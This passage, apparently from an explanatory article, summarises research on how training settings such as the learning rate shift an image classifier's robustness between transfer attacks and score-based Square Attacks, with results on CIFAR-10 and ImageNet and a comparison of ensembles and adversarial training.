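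Even ordinary training settings can change which attack works better. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights. They argue that a lower rate produces a less smooth model. This hinders transfer attacks because the model's gradients align less well with a surrogate's, but it helps attackers who query the model directly because smaller changes to the input can fool it.

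They tested this on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates and the Square Attack had 500 queries. The figures are the share of images that a ResNet-18 still classified correctly:

| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
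| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

At the usual rate of 0.1, the transfer attack beat the score-based attack on every measure of success. At 0.001 and below, the score-based attack was stronger. A comparison on only one of these networks could have favored either attack, depending on which network was used.

The ImageNet results followed the same pattern. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer from 11% to 20% but lowered accuracy under the Square Attack from 34% to 12%. It also cut ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47%, a loss more than twice as large as the gain under transfer.

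Zimmer and Karame trained all ten surrogates with default settings, so some of the protection may come from the mismatch between surrogate and target, as with adversarial training. An attacker who trained surrogates at a low rate might do better.

Averaging several networks trained on separate parts of the data gave a better balance. After a search over training settings, a group of five kept 62% accuracy under transfer and 44% under the Square Attack, with 87% on unaltered images. Adversarial training did better under both attacks, at about 69% and 68%, with about 86% on unaltered images, but it could take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model.

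A defender can run a score-based attack directly on the finished model, but measuring the risk from transfer attacks means guessing which surrogates attackers will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider testing every possible surrogate infeasible. They propose testing at least one that responds to images much as the target does and one that responds very differently, but they have not yet tried this in an experiment.
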